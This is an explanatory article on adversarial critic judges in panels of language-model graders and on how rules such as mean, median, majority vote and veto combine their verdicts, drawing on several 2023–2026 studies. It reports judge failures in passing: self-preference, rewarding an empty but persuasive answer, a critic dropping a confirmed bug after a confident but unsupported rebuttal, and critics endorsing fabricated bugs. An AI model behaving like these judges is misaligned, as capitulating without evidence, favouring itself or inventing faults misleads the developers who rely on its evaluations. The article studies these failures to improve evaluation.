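# Adversarial critic judges in panels of language models, and how their disagreement is aggregated

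## What is an adversarial critic in a panel of language-model judges?

An adversarial critic is a language model instructed to look for faults in work that other language models are grading, such as an answer to a question, a plan or a piece of code. The models that grade the work are *judges*, and several judges whose verdicts a developer combines into one decision form a *panel*. The critic belongs to the panel, but it looks for faults while the other members rate the work as a whole. Each specific fault it claims to have found is an *objection*. The procedure that combines the verdicts, such as a majority vote or an average, is the *aggregation rule*. Much of the subject concerns how that rule treats objections.

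### Why developers use models as judges

Human grading is slow and expensive, and two graders often disagree. Older automatic measures, such as BLEU for translation, count the word sequences a text shares with a reference answer, which works badly when there are many good ways to answer. A language model can instead read a question, an answer and a list of criteria, and return a score, a preference between two answers or a written critique, and it can do this thousands of times. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers came to use these verdicts to rank models, to provide the reward signal in training, and to filter training data. A judge's mistake can therefore affect model rankings and training as well as the grade of a single answer.

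*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) tested ten models on 300 patient records and gave each diagnosis four scores. That required 12,000 scores, more than any panel of doctors could supply, so the study used three models as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1). Each judge scored every diagnosis independently, without knowing which model had produced it, and the study took the mean of their scores. Compared with 300 scores from expert panels, the model judges agreed fairly well with the doctors but were consistently stricter. Using the median instead of the mean had no clear advantage, because the three judges rarely differed much. This result may not apply to a panel with an adversarial critic, whose purpose is to differ from the other judges.

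### From one judge to several

Early systems used one strong model as the only judge, so its biases directly affected the results. *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025) reviews the known biases of single judges, which include favouring long answers and phrasing that resembles their own. In one experiment it describes, GPT-4 gave high rankings to an empty but persuasively styled response.

Later papers often cite the panel in *Replacing Judges with Juries* by Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024). They had three fairly small models from different companies (Command R from Cohere, where they worked, Claude 3 Haiku from Anthropic and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI) grade each answer without seeing one another's grades. They used a majority vote for right-or-wrong questions and averaged grades on a five-point scale, where three judges often produce no clear majority. They partly wanted to reduce self-preference,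 a judge's tendency to favor its own answers. On one set of multi-step questions, each model scored highest relative to human grades when it judged itself.

On three sets of factual questions, the panel's agreement with human graders, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.763, 0.906 and 0.867, compared with 0.627, 0.841 and 0.830 for GPT-4, then the usual judge. The panel also cost seven to eight times less to run. Its advantage in agreement is real but slightly weaker than these figures suggest. Haiku alone did slightly better than the panel on the third set (0.873), and telling GPT-4 not to "overthink" raised its kappa on the first set to 0.725, so some of its deficit came from the wording of the prompt.

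These three judges all had the same job, and none of them was a critic. The panel's variety came from using models from different developers.

In *ChatEval*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave each judge a different persona but used the same model for all of them, either ChatGPT or GPT-4. One persona was a "Critic", instructed to question the other judges' judgments and make sure they were well considered. Others included a member of the general public, a psychologist and a scientist. The judges discussed the answers before giving their verdicts, which were then combined by majority vote or averaging, so they didn't have to agree.

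On 80 open-ended questions, where the task was to pick the better of two answers or call a tie, discussion raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 53.8% to 60.0% and GPT-4's from 61.3% to 63.8%. Individual human annotators averaged 71.7%. The gains amount to only about five and two questions, respectively, so they are weak evidence. When both ChatGPT judges received the same persona, accuracy fell back to 53.8%, the same as for a single judge. Chan and colleagues concluded that different roles are essential. But the experiment didn't compare panels with and without a critic, so it leaves open whether fault-finding itself helps.

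### Panels that score separately and panels that talk

The two early designs still mark the main division in the field. In the first kind, which You et al. call parallel, each judge works alone and a final step combines the results. In the second, which they call reciprocal, a judge reads what another has written and may change its own position. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) makes the same division, between panels and multi-agent discussions.

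A critic's influence depends on whether the judges can read one another's verdicts. In a parallel panel, the critic sees only the work under review. Its objection reaches the aggregation rule intact, but the other judges never read it, so a judge who overlooked the fault has no chance to reconsider. In a reciprocal panel, the critic can also challenge the other judges' verdicts. Those judges can then correct themselves or argue back, and the critic may give way. You et al. warn that the rule for stopping a discussion has to guard against agreement that suppresses useful evidence held by a minority.

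Keeping judges apart does not make them statistically independent. *Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (2026), which used five separately queried models to assess AI agents on cybersecurity tasks, explicitly warns of this. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges were wrong together so often that they amounted to about two effective votes.

### What a critic adds

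If every judge on a panel is too generous in the same way, adding judges only makes the generosity look better supported. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes this kind of leniency in a field report on months of running systems that automatically rewrite prompts for contract review and code assessment. The judges rewarded tidy names and clear comments in code, and gave too little weight to defects that show up only when one thinks through what the program will do. Wahi's diagnosis is that a lone judge has to weigh the case for the work and the case against it in a single pass, and that the model produces whichever comes more naturally. For the judges in this report, that was the favourable case. (All of them came from one model family, so this could be partly a fact about that family.)

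An adversarial critic is a judge whose whole assignment is to make the unfavourable case. A strict judge answers the same question as the rest of the panel but sets a higher bar, while a critic is asked to find what is wrong. You et al. similarly define adversarial roles as ones that take a tentative answer or judgment and produce objections or cross-examinations that later stages must address. The requirement that later stages address them is the demanding part of this definition, since without it an objection could be recorded and then ignored.

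"Adversarial" here means assigned to find fault. In computer security, the word usually describes an attacker or an input designed to fool a system, but the critic is neither. The developer uses it for the same purpose as the other judges, and its one-sided role helps the panel much as a lawyer helps a court by arguing only one side.

A survey by You and colleagues found that adversarial roles in published systems are mostly persona prompts, meaning a few sentences of instruction given to an ordinary model. Renaming a judge "Critic" changes very little if it repeats the same overall scoring task, and the survey does not count such a system as collaborative checking.

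### Three powers a critic may hold

Critics with identical instructions can have very different effects, depending on what the system does with their objections. A critic may advise whoever decides, cast one vote among several, or block the work.

In CourtEval, one of the systems in Yu's review, the critic is an adviser. A grader model gives a first score, the critic argues that the score is wrong, and a defender answers the critic. The grader then revises the score or keeps it, so the critic can affect the score only by persuading the grader. The DEBATE system similarly sets a devil's advocate against a scorer.

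A critic that votes has a guaranteed but small effect on the panel's result. In ChatEval, for example, the Critic persona questions the other judges during the discussion, and its final verdict counts as much as the Psychologist persona's.

A critic with a *veto* can fail the work by rejecting it, whatever the other judges conclude. A system can give judges this power without calling any of them a critic. In *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026), committees of models accept a database query only when every judge agrees, so each judge in effect has a veto. Other systems have critics check work before it goes further. The critic in *Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture for Traceable, Risk-Aware Human-AI Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) examines each recommendation before anyone sees it, and accepts it, sends it back for revision or escalates it. In *An Extensible Agentic Framework for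 Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026), a committee of critics must approve certain computing jobs before they run.

Wahi proposes a narrower form of blocking. A "Challenger" looks for listed defects, and if a separate adjudicator verifies one, the score cannot exceed a fixed limit. For instance, a program with a confirmed critical resource leak can score at most 2 out of 5 for robustness. The Challenger establishes that the defect exists but does not decide how much it matters. Wahi has not tested the design and makes no claims about its performance.

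These powers correspond loosely to the three common ways of reaching a decision that Tillmann (2025) identifies in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*: a single judge, a majority vote, and consensus. An advisory critic needs a single judge to advise, and a voting critic belongs to a majority system. Tillmann uses "consensus" to mean that nobody disagrees, so any member who holds out can stop the decision.

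*Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026) isolates the effect of a critic's power from the effect of its quality. One model picked the best of seven policy options under a fixed constraint, and a second model reviewed the pick. Ali then applied two different rules to the same written review. Under the first rule, the reviewer's recommendation always replaced the original choice. Under the second, it did so only if the review correctly showed that the original broke the constraint and that the replacement did not. When the original choice was already correct, the first rule replaced it with a wrong one in 85 of 96 cases for each of the two models tested. The second rule never did, but it also prevented the reviewer from improving choices that were permissible but second-best.

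The wording of the form also affected the results. The original form always asked the reviewer to recommend a choice, which could be the existing one. When Ali added explicit options to retain, replace or escalate, Qwen3-8B left all 48 correct choices unchanged, while Mistral-Small-24B replaced all 48. The test covered only these two small models on synthetic tasks, with one reviewer and no panel. Still, Mistral-Small-24B's replacements are a good reason not to treat an objection as proof of a fault.

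### An example: the missing kidney warning

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the usual daily dose of a medicine. The answer clearly states the correct dose for a healthy adult but omits the warning that patients with kidney disease need a lower one. The pass mark is 4 out of 5. Three judges score the answer 4, 4 and 5, while the critic gives it 1, citing the missing warning.

| Aggregation rule | Calculation | Outcome |
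|---|---|---|
| Mean | (4 + 4 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 3.5 | Fails |
| Median | Middle of 1, 4, 4, 5 = 4 | Passes |
| Majority vote | 3 pass, 1 fail | Passes |

The four verdicts are the same in every row, so whether the answer passes depends only on which formula the developer chose. None of the three results contains any reference to the warning. The mean fails the answer but doesn't show why. Scores of 3, 3, 4 and 4 also average 3.5, and the average in the example would be the same if the critic had given its 1 for poor layout. A developer who receives only "3.5, fail" cannot tell whether the answer has a dangerous omission or is just mediocre, and so doesn't know what to fix.

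The outcome also depends on the critic's power. A critic with a veto blocks the answer. If the critic only advises, it points out the missing warning to whoever decides, and that reader alone determines whether the answer is accepted.

The panel can fail in two opposite ways. First, it can accept the answer despite a sound objection, and a patient with kidney disease takes the full dose. This happens when the median or the vote overrides the critic, when the other judges persuade the critic to drop the objection, or when the deciding model reads the objection and keeps its score. Second, the critic can decide the outcome alone when its objection is false. If kidney disease makes no difference to the dose of this medicine, the mean and the veto still reject a good answer, even though the other three judges were right.

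Letting a critic decide alone sometimes works. In *RTLC* (2026), a critic reads a batch of candidate verdicts and writes the final one, with no vote. It disagreed with the majority on 24 items and was right on 18 of them.

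## What does a majority vote do to a lone objection?

A majority vote discards a lone objection, as in the kidney example, where the critic lost by three votes to one. In a panel of three, a critic's vote can change the result only when the other two judges disagree with each other. Whether discarding the objection is sensible depends on how likely the other judges are to be wrong together. The classical argument for majority voting assumes that they rarely are.

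### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published an argument about how group size affects majority votes. Suppose an odd number of voters choose between two options, one of which is correct, and each voter independently picks the correct one with the same probability *p*. If *p* is above one half, the majority becomes more likely to be correct as the group grows, with a probability approaching 1. If *p* is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be correct.

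Take three independent judges who are each right 80% of the time:

- All three are right in 0.8³ = 51.2% of cases.
- Exactly two are right in 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4% of cases.
- The majority is therefore right in 89.6% of cases.

Nine such judges would reach 98.0%.

Even under Condorcet's ideal conditions, the three-judge panel fails in 10.4% of cases. All three judges are wrong in only 0.8% of cases, and in the other 9.6% one judge is right but outvoted. So in nearly all of its mistakes, the panel overrules a correct verdict. The vote is still worth taking under these conditions, because a lone dissenter is wrong four times out of five.

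This result depends on the judges being independent, meaning that, given the correct answer, one judge's mistake doesn't make another judge any more or less likely to make it too. Suppose instead that in three cases out of eight the judges all share one verdict, which is right 80% of the time, and that they judge independently in the rest. Each judge is exactly as accurate as before, but the majority is now right in only 86% of cases. If they always shared a verdict, the figure would be 80%, the same as for a single judge, and the developer would be paying for two extra judges that add no accuracy.

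Errors can also overlap in a more damaging way, making the majority less accurate than any judge on the panel. Judges A and B might both be wrong in 10% of cases, A and C in another 10%, and B and C in another 10%, with all three right in the remaining 70%. Each judge is then right 80% of the time, but the majority is right only 70% of the time. In every case the panel gets wrong, two judges outvote the one who was right.

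### The effective number of votes

Survey statisticians have long had the same problem, since interviewing five people from one household tells you less than interviewing five strangers. Their standard correction, due to Leslie Kish (1965), also works for judges:

*effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)*

Here *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the correlation between two judges' errors, averaged over all pairs. If *n* measurements each have variance σ² and their average correlation is *r*, their mean has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The mean of *m* independent measurements, each with variance σ², has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the formula. With no correlation, *n* judges count as *n* votes, and with perfect correlation they count as one. If *r* is above zero, they never count as more than 1/*r* votes, however many judges the developer adds.

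Correlation between judges has to be measured on their errors rather than their verdicts. Two excellent judges agree on almost everything because they are both right, and that agreement shouldn't count against them.

The formula also describes the precision of an average, not the accuracy of a majority vote. The two imaginary panels above both have an average error correlation of 0.375, and so 3/1.75 = 1.7 effective votes, but one is right 86% of the time and the other 70%. Finding out how much correlation harms a real panel therefore requires measuring the panel's accuracy as well.

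### Nine judges, about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured both with a panel of nine models from seven developers: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. All nine received the same instructions, so none was a critic.

Three of the four tests came from ChaosNLI, a collection in which 100 people labelled every item. In its MNLI and SNLI parts, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In the AlphaNLI part, the judge picks the more plausible of two explanations. In the fourth test, RewardBench, it picks the better of two chatbot answers. Each test had 1,000 items. On the ChaosNLI items, Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it differed from the most common human label, scored each answer 1 if wrong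 and 0 if right, and correlated these scores for all 36 pairs of judges. On MNLI the average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges amounted to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes.

Kohli then estimated how accurate the same nine judges would have been if they had erred independently. To do this, Kohli calculated how often each judge mistook one label for another, separately for items on which people mostly agreed, partly agreed and mostly disagreed, and used those error rates to simulate 10,000 independent votes on every item.

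| Test | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel falls 7 to 22 percentage points short of the prediction, and on three of the four tests it does worse than its best member. (Picking out the best member requires the correct answers, which a developer usually doesn't have.)

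Some of the overlap occurs because hard items are hard for everybody. In Kohli's data on human annotators, ten labels drawn independently at random from the answers to each item were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes. Nine effective votes was therefore not a realistic target on these items, and it is fairer to compare about 2.2 to 2.5 for the models with 4 to 6 for people.

All nine judges gave the same verdict on 319 of the MNLI items, and 29 of those verdicts (9.1%) were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, the rate would have been around 0.02%. When eight judges agree against a lone critic, their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than it would be if they erred independently.

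Rewording the instructions, reversing the order of the labels and raising the sampling temperature made little difference, leaving the MNLI figure between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Choosing models from different developers didn't help much either. The most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.60. By Kish's formula, if those two outvote a third judge, their votes count as about 1.25 independent votes.

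These are classification tasks with one-word answers or a choice between two options, and most of the judges are now at least one model generation old. The experiment also can't show whether a judge told to look for faults would make different mistakes from the rest, which is the hope behind adding a critic.

### Can a better formula recover the loss?

If plain vote-counting wastes information, a different aggregation rule might recover it. Kohli tried two established ones. Accuracy-weighted voting gives more weight to more accurate judges, with accuracy measured here against the correct answers on separate items. Dawid-Skene estimation (1979) doesn't require correct answers. It starts from the majority verdicts, uses them to estimate how often each judge makes each kind of mistake, revises the verdicts using those estimates, and repeats both steps until nothing changes.

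Neither accuracy weighting nor Dawid-Skene helped much. Accuracy weighting gained 0.2 points on MNLI and nothing elsewhere. Dawid-Skene lost 1.3 points on MNLI and gained 0.8 on AlphaNLI, closing 10.5% of the gap there. The paper's headline claim that established methods close "at most 11%" of the gap comes from this AlphaNLI result and covers only the two methods Kohli considered stable. Another rule, which gives less weight to judges whose errors overlap, closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but lost 2.5 points on AlphaNLI.

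Kohli concludes that the judges are the bottleneck and that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent vote from them. That is a reasonable reading of these four tests but too strong as a general rule. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, point out that majority voting, its weighted versions and Dawid-Skene all assume that judges err independently once the true label is fixed. Their own rule drops this assumption. It has a term for each judge and one for each pair of judges, and the pair terms can depend on the true label. Agreement between two judges therefore counts for less if they tend to agree whatever the true label is, but it is itself evidence of toxicity if they tend to agree only when a comment is toxic.

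With six judges, this rule was more accurate than a plain majority on all three tasks: 0.90 against 0.80 for judging whether a passage answers a question, 0.79 against 0.69 for spotting toxic comments, and 0.68 against 0.60 for spotting faulty summaries. Weighted voting reached only 0.82, 0.72 and 0.61. The rule learns from the judges' votes alone, but it needs votes on many items, between 1,000 and 3,000 per task in these results. The comparison also omits the best single judge, the baseline against which Kohli's panel looked worst. Since the two papers share no test data, we don't know whether the pair terms would have closed Kohli's gap.

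The same paper shows a theoretical limit to Condorcet's promise, using a case in which every judge is better than chance but the judges sometimes choose the wrong answer together. A rule that assumes independence treats their agreement as overwhelming evidence, so it keeps making a fixed share of errors however many judges the developer adds.

A panel with a low effective count can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labelling e-commerce data, 21 judge configurations had an average error correlation of 0.36, making them worth about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel beat every individual judge. Errors were more correlated within model families (0.53) than between them (0.34), whereas Kohli found a difference of only about 0.05. The benefit of mixing developers seems to depend on the task.

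Another option is to change the panel's members. Li and colleagues' 32 judges counted as about two votes by Kish's formula, but as 2.3 to 6.5, depending on the task and method, when the panel's spread of answers was compared with the spread among human annotators. The figure of two votes therefore depends partly on how effective size is defined. Li and colleagues then took the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two. In all eight cases they tried, some swap raised both accuracy (by 0.1 to 1.1 points) and one of these broader measures of effective size (by 25% to 56%). The removed models were among the six most accurate, and their replacements ranked 15th or lower. The accuracy gains are small, and finding the swaps required human labels, but the results show that a weaker judge that makes different mistakes can help a panel more than another strong one.

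### When the outvoted judge saw the conflict

Unlike these experiments, *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) examines what the outvoted judges had noticed, for one kind of disagreement. It uses AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims with evidence collected by human annotators. A judge can answer that the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, is insufficient, or is CONFLICTING, meaning there is material evidence on both sides. Xu gave 150 claims labeled CONFLICTING, with the annotators' evidence, to a panel of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, which decided by majority vote.

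The panel picked a side on 28 of the 150 claims, even though its instructions strongly discouraged this. They gave four descriptions of when to answer "conflicting" and three worked examples, and explicitly warned against turning a mixed case into a refutation. When Xu later gave four newer models a neutral wording that only named and briefly explained the four options, each picked a side on about 60% of the conflicting claims, compared with 21% to 48% under the stronger instructions.

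One of the 28 claims lacked a complete set of votes. In 14 of the other 27, all three judges picked the same side. In the remaining 13, two judges picked the same side and outvoted a third who declined to pick one.

In one case, three judges assessed the claim that waving the British flag will get you arrested for breach of the peace. The evidence contained a general rule that it won't and a qualification about Northern Ireland, where the police treat some flag displays as a public order matter. One judge answered "conflicting", but the other two followed the general rule, and the panel returned "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.89. The dissenting verdict amounted to an objection that the others had ignored part of the evidence, although the judge that gave it had not been assigned the role of critic.

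A different aggregation rule could have prevented the errors on the 13 claims with a dissenter, because the dissenting vote signaled a possible problem, but not on the 14 unanimous ones. A rule that uses only the votes has to treat three votes for "refutes" the same way whether the claim is plainly false or the judges have all overlooked the same qualification. The split was different on a second test of 100 claims, which Xu built by joining sentences that support and refute the same claim. There, two judges picked a side against one dissenter on 22 claims, and all three picked a side on 13.

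### Letting any judge report a conflict

Xu tried letting the panel take a side only if no judge answers "conflicting", which gives every judge a veto over one-sided verdicts. The number of conflicting claims on which the panel took a side fell from 28 to 15, a drop that matches the 13 outvoted dissenters. Conflict recall, the share of conflicting claims that the panel labels as such, rose from 0.773 to 0.893.

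The rule lowered accuracy from 0.780 to 0.670 on the sample's 100 claims whose evidence points one way. It gained 13 correct verdicts on conflicting claims but lost 11 on these, because a single mistaken report of conflict is now enough to block a correct answer.

That looks like a fair trade only because Xu's sample contains more conflicting claims than one-sided ones. In AVeriTeC's development set, 38 of 500 claims are conflicting and 427 are one-sided. If the sample's rates held there, the rule would correct the verdicts on about three conflicting claims and make about 47 correct verdicts wrong. The rule is worth using only if wrongly taking a side does about fourteen times as much harm as wrongly reporting a conflict. That could be true for medical advice, but it seems unlikely for most fact-checking. Whether a lone dissenter should have this much power also depends on how often such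 dissenters are right, and the rule doesn't account for this because it treats every report of conflict alike.

All of these counts depend on the dataset's labels being correct, and nobody has independently validated the conflicting labels. Xu planned a blind review by two people but completed only a trial round of 20 claims. One reviewer thought three claims should keep the conflicting label, and the other thought two different ones should. Some of the panel's 28 errors may therefore be defensible readings of the evidence, and some of the outvoted judges may have been wrong.

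For the unanimous claims, a panel needs information that isn't in the votes. Xu found signs that the judges could supply it. In a separate test, the four newer models first gave verdicts on the AVeriTeC claims. Xu then asked each model, in a fresh conversation, only whether the evidence contained material support and material refutation, with a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra found both on 29 of the 44 conflicting claims where it had taken a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so on 28 of 45. On one-sided claims that they had judged correctly, they reported both only 8% and 12% of the time, respectively. So these two models could identify most of the conflicts they had missed if they were asked separately about support and refutation. The other two models failed a check that Xu had set in advance, so their results don't count either way.

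When GPT-5.6 Terra had to list the evidence on each side before giving its verdict, it took a side on 17 fewer conflicting claims, but it also mistakenly called 11 more of the 100 one-sided claims conflicting.

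## What should a critic report besides a verdict?

In Xu's last experiments, two models found most of the conflicts they had missed once Xu asked them for a quotation for each side. A developer can ask a critic for the same kind of detail every time by replacing a bare score or vote with a *structured signal*, a report with fixed fields such as the fault, its evidence and its severity. The other judges can then check the objection rather than just count it.

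### The fields of an objection

Six fields cover most of the information a panel needs about an objection. The right-hand column of this table gives entries for the kidney example, which were written as an illustration and are not output from a real system.

| Field | What it records | Kidney example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim attacked | The exact statement the critic disputes | The answer gives one daily dose for adults, with no exceptions |
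| Evidence | Something another judge can check | The medicine's official label, which sets a lower dose for patients with kidney disease |
| Severity | The harm done if the objection is right | High: a patient could take too much |
| Confidence | How likely the critic thinks it is to be right | 90% |
| What would settle it | The check that would confirm or refute it | Read the dosing section of the current label |
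| Status | The state of the objection after a reply | Open |

The evidence field matters most because it lets another judge check the objection without trusting the critic. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), which uses critic models to test answers to questions, requires a critique by definition to include a *witness*, such as a counterexample or a failing test, that gives a verifier enough to evaluate the claim. The paper counts a critique as valid if a given verifier upholds it within a fixed budget, so a sound objection can be rejected because checking it takes too long.

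The same work sorts critiques into three types: errors in the answer, ambiguities in the question that change the answer, and omissions that make the answer impossible to verify within the budget. The kidney objection is closest to the second type, because the stated dose is right for a healthy adult but the right dose for this user depends on something the user didn't mention. Recording the type helps the developer choose a remedy. In this case, asking the user about kidney disease might work as well as adding a warning.

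A critic should report severity and confidence separately because a single score mixes them up. A critic that gives 3 out of 5 may be certain of a small fault, which needs a quick correction, or may only suspect a grave one, which needs checking. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), raters similarly grade a critique's strength, roughly how much it would damage the position if it were right, separately from its correctness. Adding a badly wrong claim to a good critique typically lowers its correctness but not its strength. A critique that complains only that a position "does not justify its claims" should generally get zero for strength.

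Suppose another judge replies that the user never mentioned kidney disease. That judge accepts the evidence and disputes only the severity, so the panel has nothing more to look up, but it needs a policy on whether answers must carry warnings for patients who may not be the ones asking. If the label instead gives the same dose for everyone, the objection fails, and the developer has a reason to set aside the critic's score of 1. The other three scores average 4.33, so the answer passes.

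*Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* (2026) has a procedure for updating the status field. When a referee agent raises a serious objection to a proposed research conjecture, a second agent from a different model family checks it, with a budget of $2 and 40 steps. The instructions tell the second agent to open any result that the objection cites and to verify any counterexample. It then chooses one of four outcomes:

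- *standing*, if the objection is correct and as severe as stated
- *downgraded*, if it is correct but less severe
- *resolved*, if it is mistaken, with the exact reason
- *cannot_assess*, if the agent could not check it, with a note of what is missing

The "downgraded" outcome saves a true objection whose author exaggerated it, and "cannot_assess" stops an unchecked objection from passing as a refuted one.

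*Beyond Natural Language* (2026), which proposes a formal language for scientific claims made by AI agents, calls a claim "justified" when at least one complete argument for it survives the objections raised so far. It stresses that such labels describe the declared case for a claim and do not establish that the claim is true. If no critic had raised kidney disease, the dosage claim could have counted as justified.

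### Adversarial Review

In *Adversarial Review*, Qiu and Gill (2026) tested the effect of changing the form of a critic's report while keeping the same agents. Their system uses three agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A main agent writes code, a reviewer looks for bugs in it, and a critic decides whether each bug the reviewer flagged is real and whether the reviewer missed any.

The agents work in two nested loops. In the inner loop, the reviewer and critic exchange only text and the code is frozen, which prevents the agents from rewriting it while they still disagree about what is wrong with it. If the critic disagrees with the review, the reviewer writes a new one, and they continue until they agree or reach a limit of five rounds. In the outer loop, the main agent then edits the code, and a new inner loop begins on the edited version. The process ends when the reviewer's first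 review in an inner loop finds no flaws and the critic agrees with it.

Qiu and Gill first tried the system on 105 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that checks programs with hidden tests.

| Method | Agents | All 105 problems | 57 hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code written once, no review | 1 | 77% | 35 solved |
| Model criticises and revises its own code | 1 | 77% | 35 solved |
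| One reviewer | 2 | 77% | 36 solved |
| Two independent reviewers | 3 | 75% | 34 solved |
| MARS | 5 | 82% | 39 solved |
| Adversarial Review | 3 | 87% | 43 solved |

MARS is a published review system that already uses structured reports. Three reviewers work separately, and each gives a decision, a confidence score from 1 to 5, a justification and, if it rejects the code, a list of errors. A meta-reviewer then decides, with instructions to weigh the evidence instead of counting votes and a warning that a reviewer "can be confidently wrong". (One sentence in the running text credits MARS with 85% and 43 hard problems, but the gains stated in that same sentence match the 82% and 39 in the table.)

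Adversarial Review's lead over MARS is about five problems, and Qiu and Gill give no confidence intervals. Some of that lead could come from extra chances to fix the code rather than from the critic. MARS stopped after two rounds of review and revision, whereas Qiu and Gill mention no limit on how often the main agent could edit its code under Adversarial Review on this benchmark.

### Three verdicts instead of two

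In this first version, the critic ended its report with either AGREE or DISAGREE. Qiu and Gill then tested the inner loop by itself on SWE-PRBench, a set of 100 real pull requests (proposed changes to a program). The agents only had to review the changes. GPT-5.2 compared their comments with those of the original human reviewers. Each method received an F1 score, which is high only if most of the method's comments match a human comment and the method finds most of the human comments.

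Here the critic made the results worse. Adversarial Review scored 0.457, below a single reviewer (0.495), MARS (0.501) and two independent reviewers (0.503). Qiu and Gill examined individual reviews to find out why.

In one case, the reviewer approved a change that contained a bug. The critic raised the bug, which Qiu and Gill confirmed by hand was real. The reviewer answered with a confident general argument about the file and cited no code. The critic then switched to AGREE, and the final review left the bug out. Qiu and Gill call this *false consensus*, meaning agreement that the evidence does not support. Anyone reading only the final verdicts would have thought that two agents had independently approved the code. MARS, whose reviewers never see one another's reports, caught the bug.

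Another review had the opposite problem. The reviewer reported one real bug and two or three hedged concerns. The critic endorsed all of them and added a speculative bug of its own. GPT-5.2 classified three of the five resulting comments as fabricated.

Qiu and Gill responded by splitting DISAGREE into two verdicts and specifying how to reply to each. In this table, a *flag* is a bug the reviewer reported.

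| Critic's verdict | Meaning | Reviewer's required reply |
|---|---|---|
| AGREE | The critic accepts the review | Keep every flag unchanged |
| DISAGREE_EVIDENCE | The critic cites code that contradicts a flag | Revise the flag in light of that code, or drop it |
| DISAGREE_CONCERN | The critic doubts a flag but cannot cite code against it | Cite code that confirms the bug and keep the flag, or cite code that refutes it and drop the flag |

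A critic that returns DISAGREE_EVIDENCE has already supplied evidence for its objection, whereas DISAGREE_CONCERN requires the reviewer to look for evidence in the code. The critic's instructions forbid using DISAGREE_CONCERN to dismiss a finding, and the reviewer's instructions forbid dropping a flag merely because the critic called it speculative. Labeling objections by type also makes it possible to give evidence more weight than doubt when combining a panel's verdicts.

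With the new instructions, F1 rose from 0.457 to 0.533, the best score of the five. The result needs testing on new data, because Qiu and Gill designed the new verdicts after studying failures on the same benchmark and measured the improvement on the same 100 pull requests. The lead over two independent reviewers is only 0.030. The scoring can also count a comment as a mistake when it describes a real bug that the human reviewer missed.

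The experiment also cannot show that the verdict types caused the improvement, because the revised instructions contain another new rule. It tells the reviewer to include any missed bug the critic adds, whichever verdict the critic gives. That rule addresses the bug that vanished more directly, because the reviewer in that case had approved the code and had no flags for the critic to contradict. But a reviewer that must accept every addition will also accept false ones, such as the speculative bug in the other review. Testing the new rule and the new verdicts separately would show which one helped.

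Qiu and Gill's largest experiment used the original two verdicts. On the 500 real software issues in SWE-bench Verified, Adversarial Review fixed 75.2%, compared with 72.6% for MARS and 71.6% for the same coding assistant with no review. Adversarial Review used about 4.5 times as many tokens (the units of text developers pay for) as the assistant alone.

In one successful repair, the critic pointed out that the reviewer was treating a symptom, and the main agent then fixed the underlying cause. In a failed repair, the task was to add one option for writing tables. The reviewer raised the case of a user calling a separate reading function, and the critic didn't object that this was outside the task. The main agent changed that behaviour too, and its patch failed the tests, although the assistant alone had solved the issue with a smaller patch. A "claim attacked" field might have helped if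 it had required the reviewer to name the part of the task that the code failed to meet.

### Leaving an objection unresolved

Qiu and Gill's rules require the reply to DISAGREE_CONCERN to confirm or refute the bug, so they don't cover a doubt that no code in the change can settle. Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, allow a doubt to stay unresolved. Their agents debate questions with no agreed answer, such as whether free will exists. An agent whose position is attacked can refute the challenge, concede it or defer. An adjudicator model then rules the critique valid, the rebuttal valid, or the matter unresolved.

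The adjudicator scores each side from 0 to 1 for logic and for ethics, and the system combines the two scores using weights that the user chooses. A side wins only if its combined score exceeds the other's by at least a set threshold. For example, if the threshold is 0.2 and the defender scores 0.6, a challenger who scores 0.9 wins, but if the challenger scores 0.7, the exchange ends unresolved.

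A critique ruled valid forces the defender to weaken some part of its position, and a rebuttal ruled valid strengthens the part under attack. An unresolved challenge goes on the defender's list of uncertainties. It has no numerical strength there, so it doesn't lower the position's score. The defender can mark the challenge as resolved when it later revises its position.

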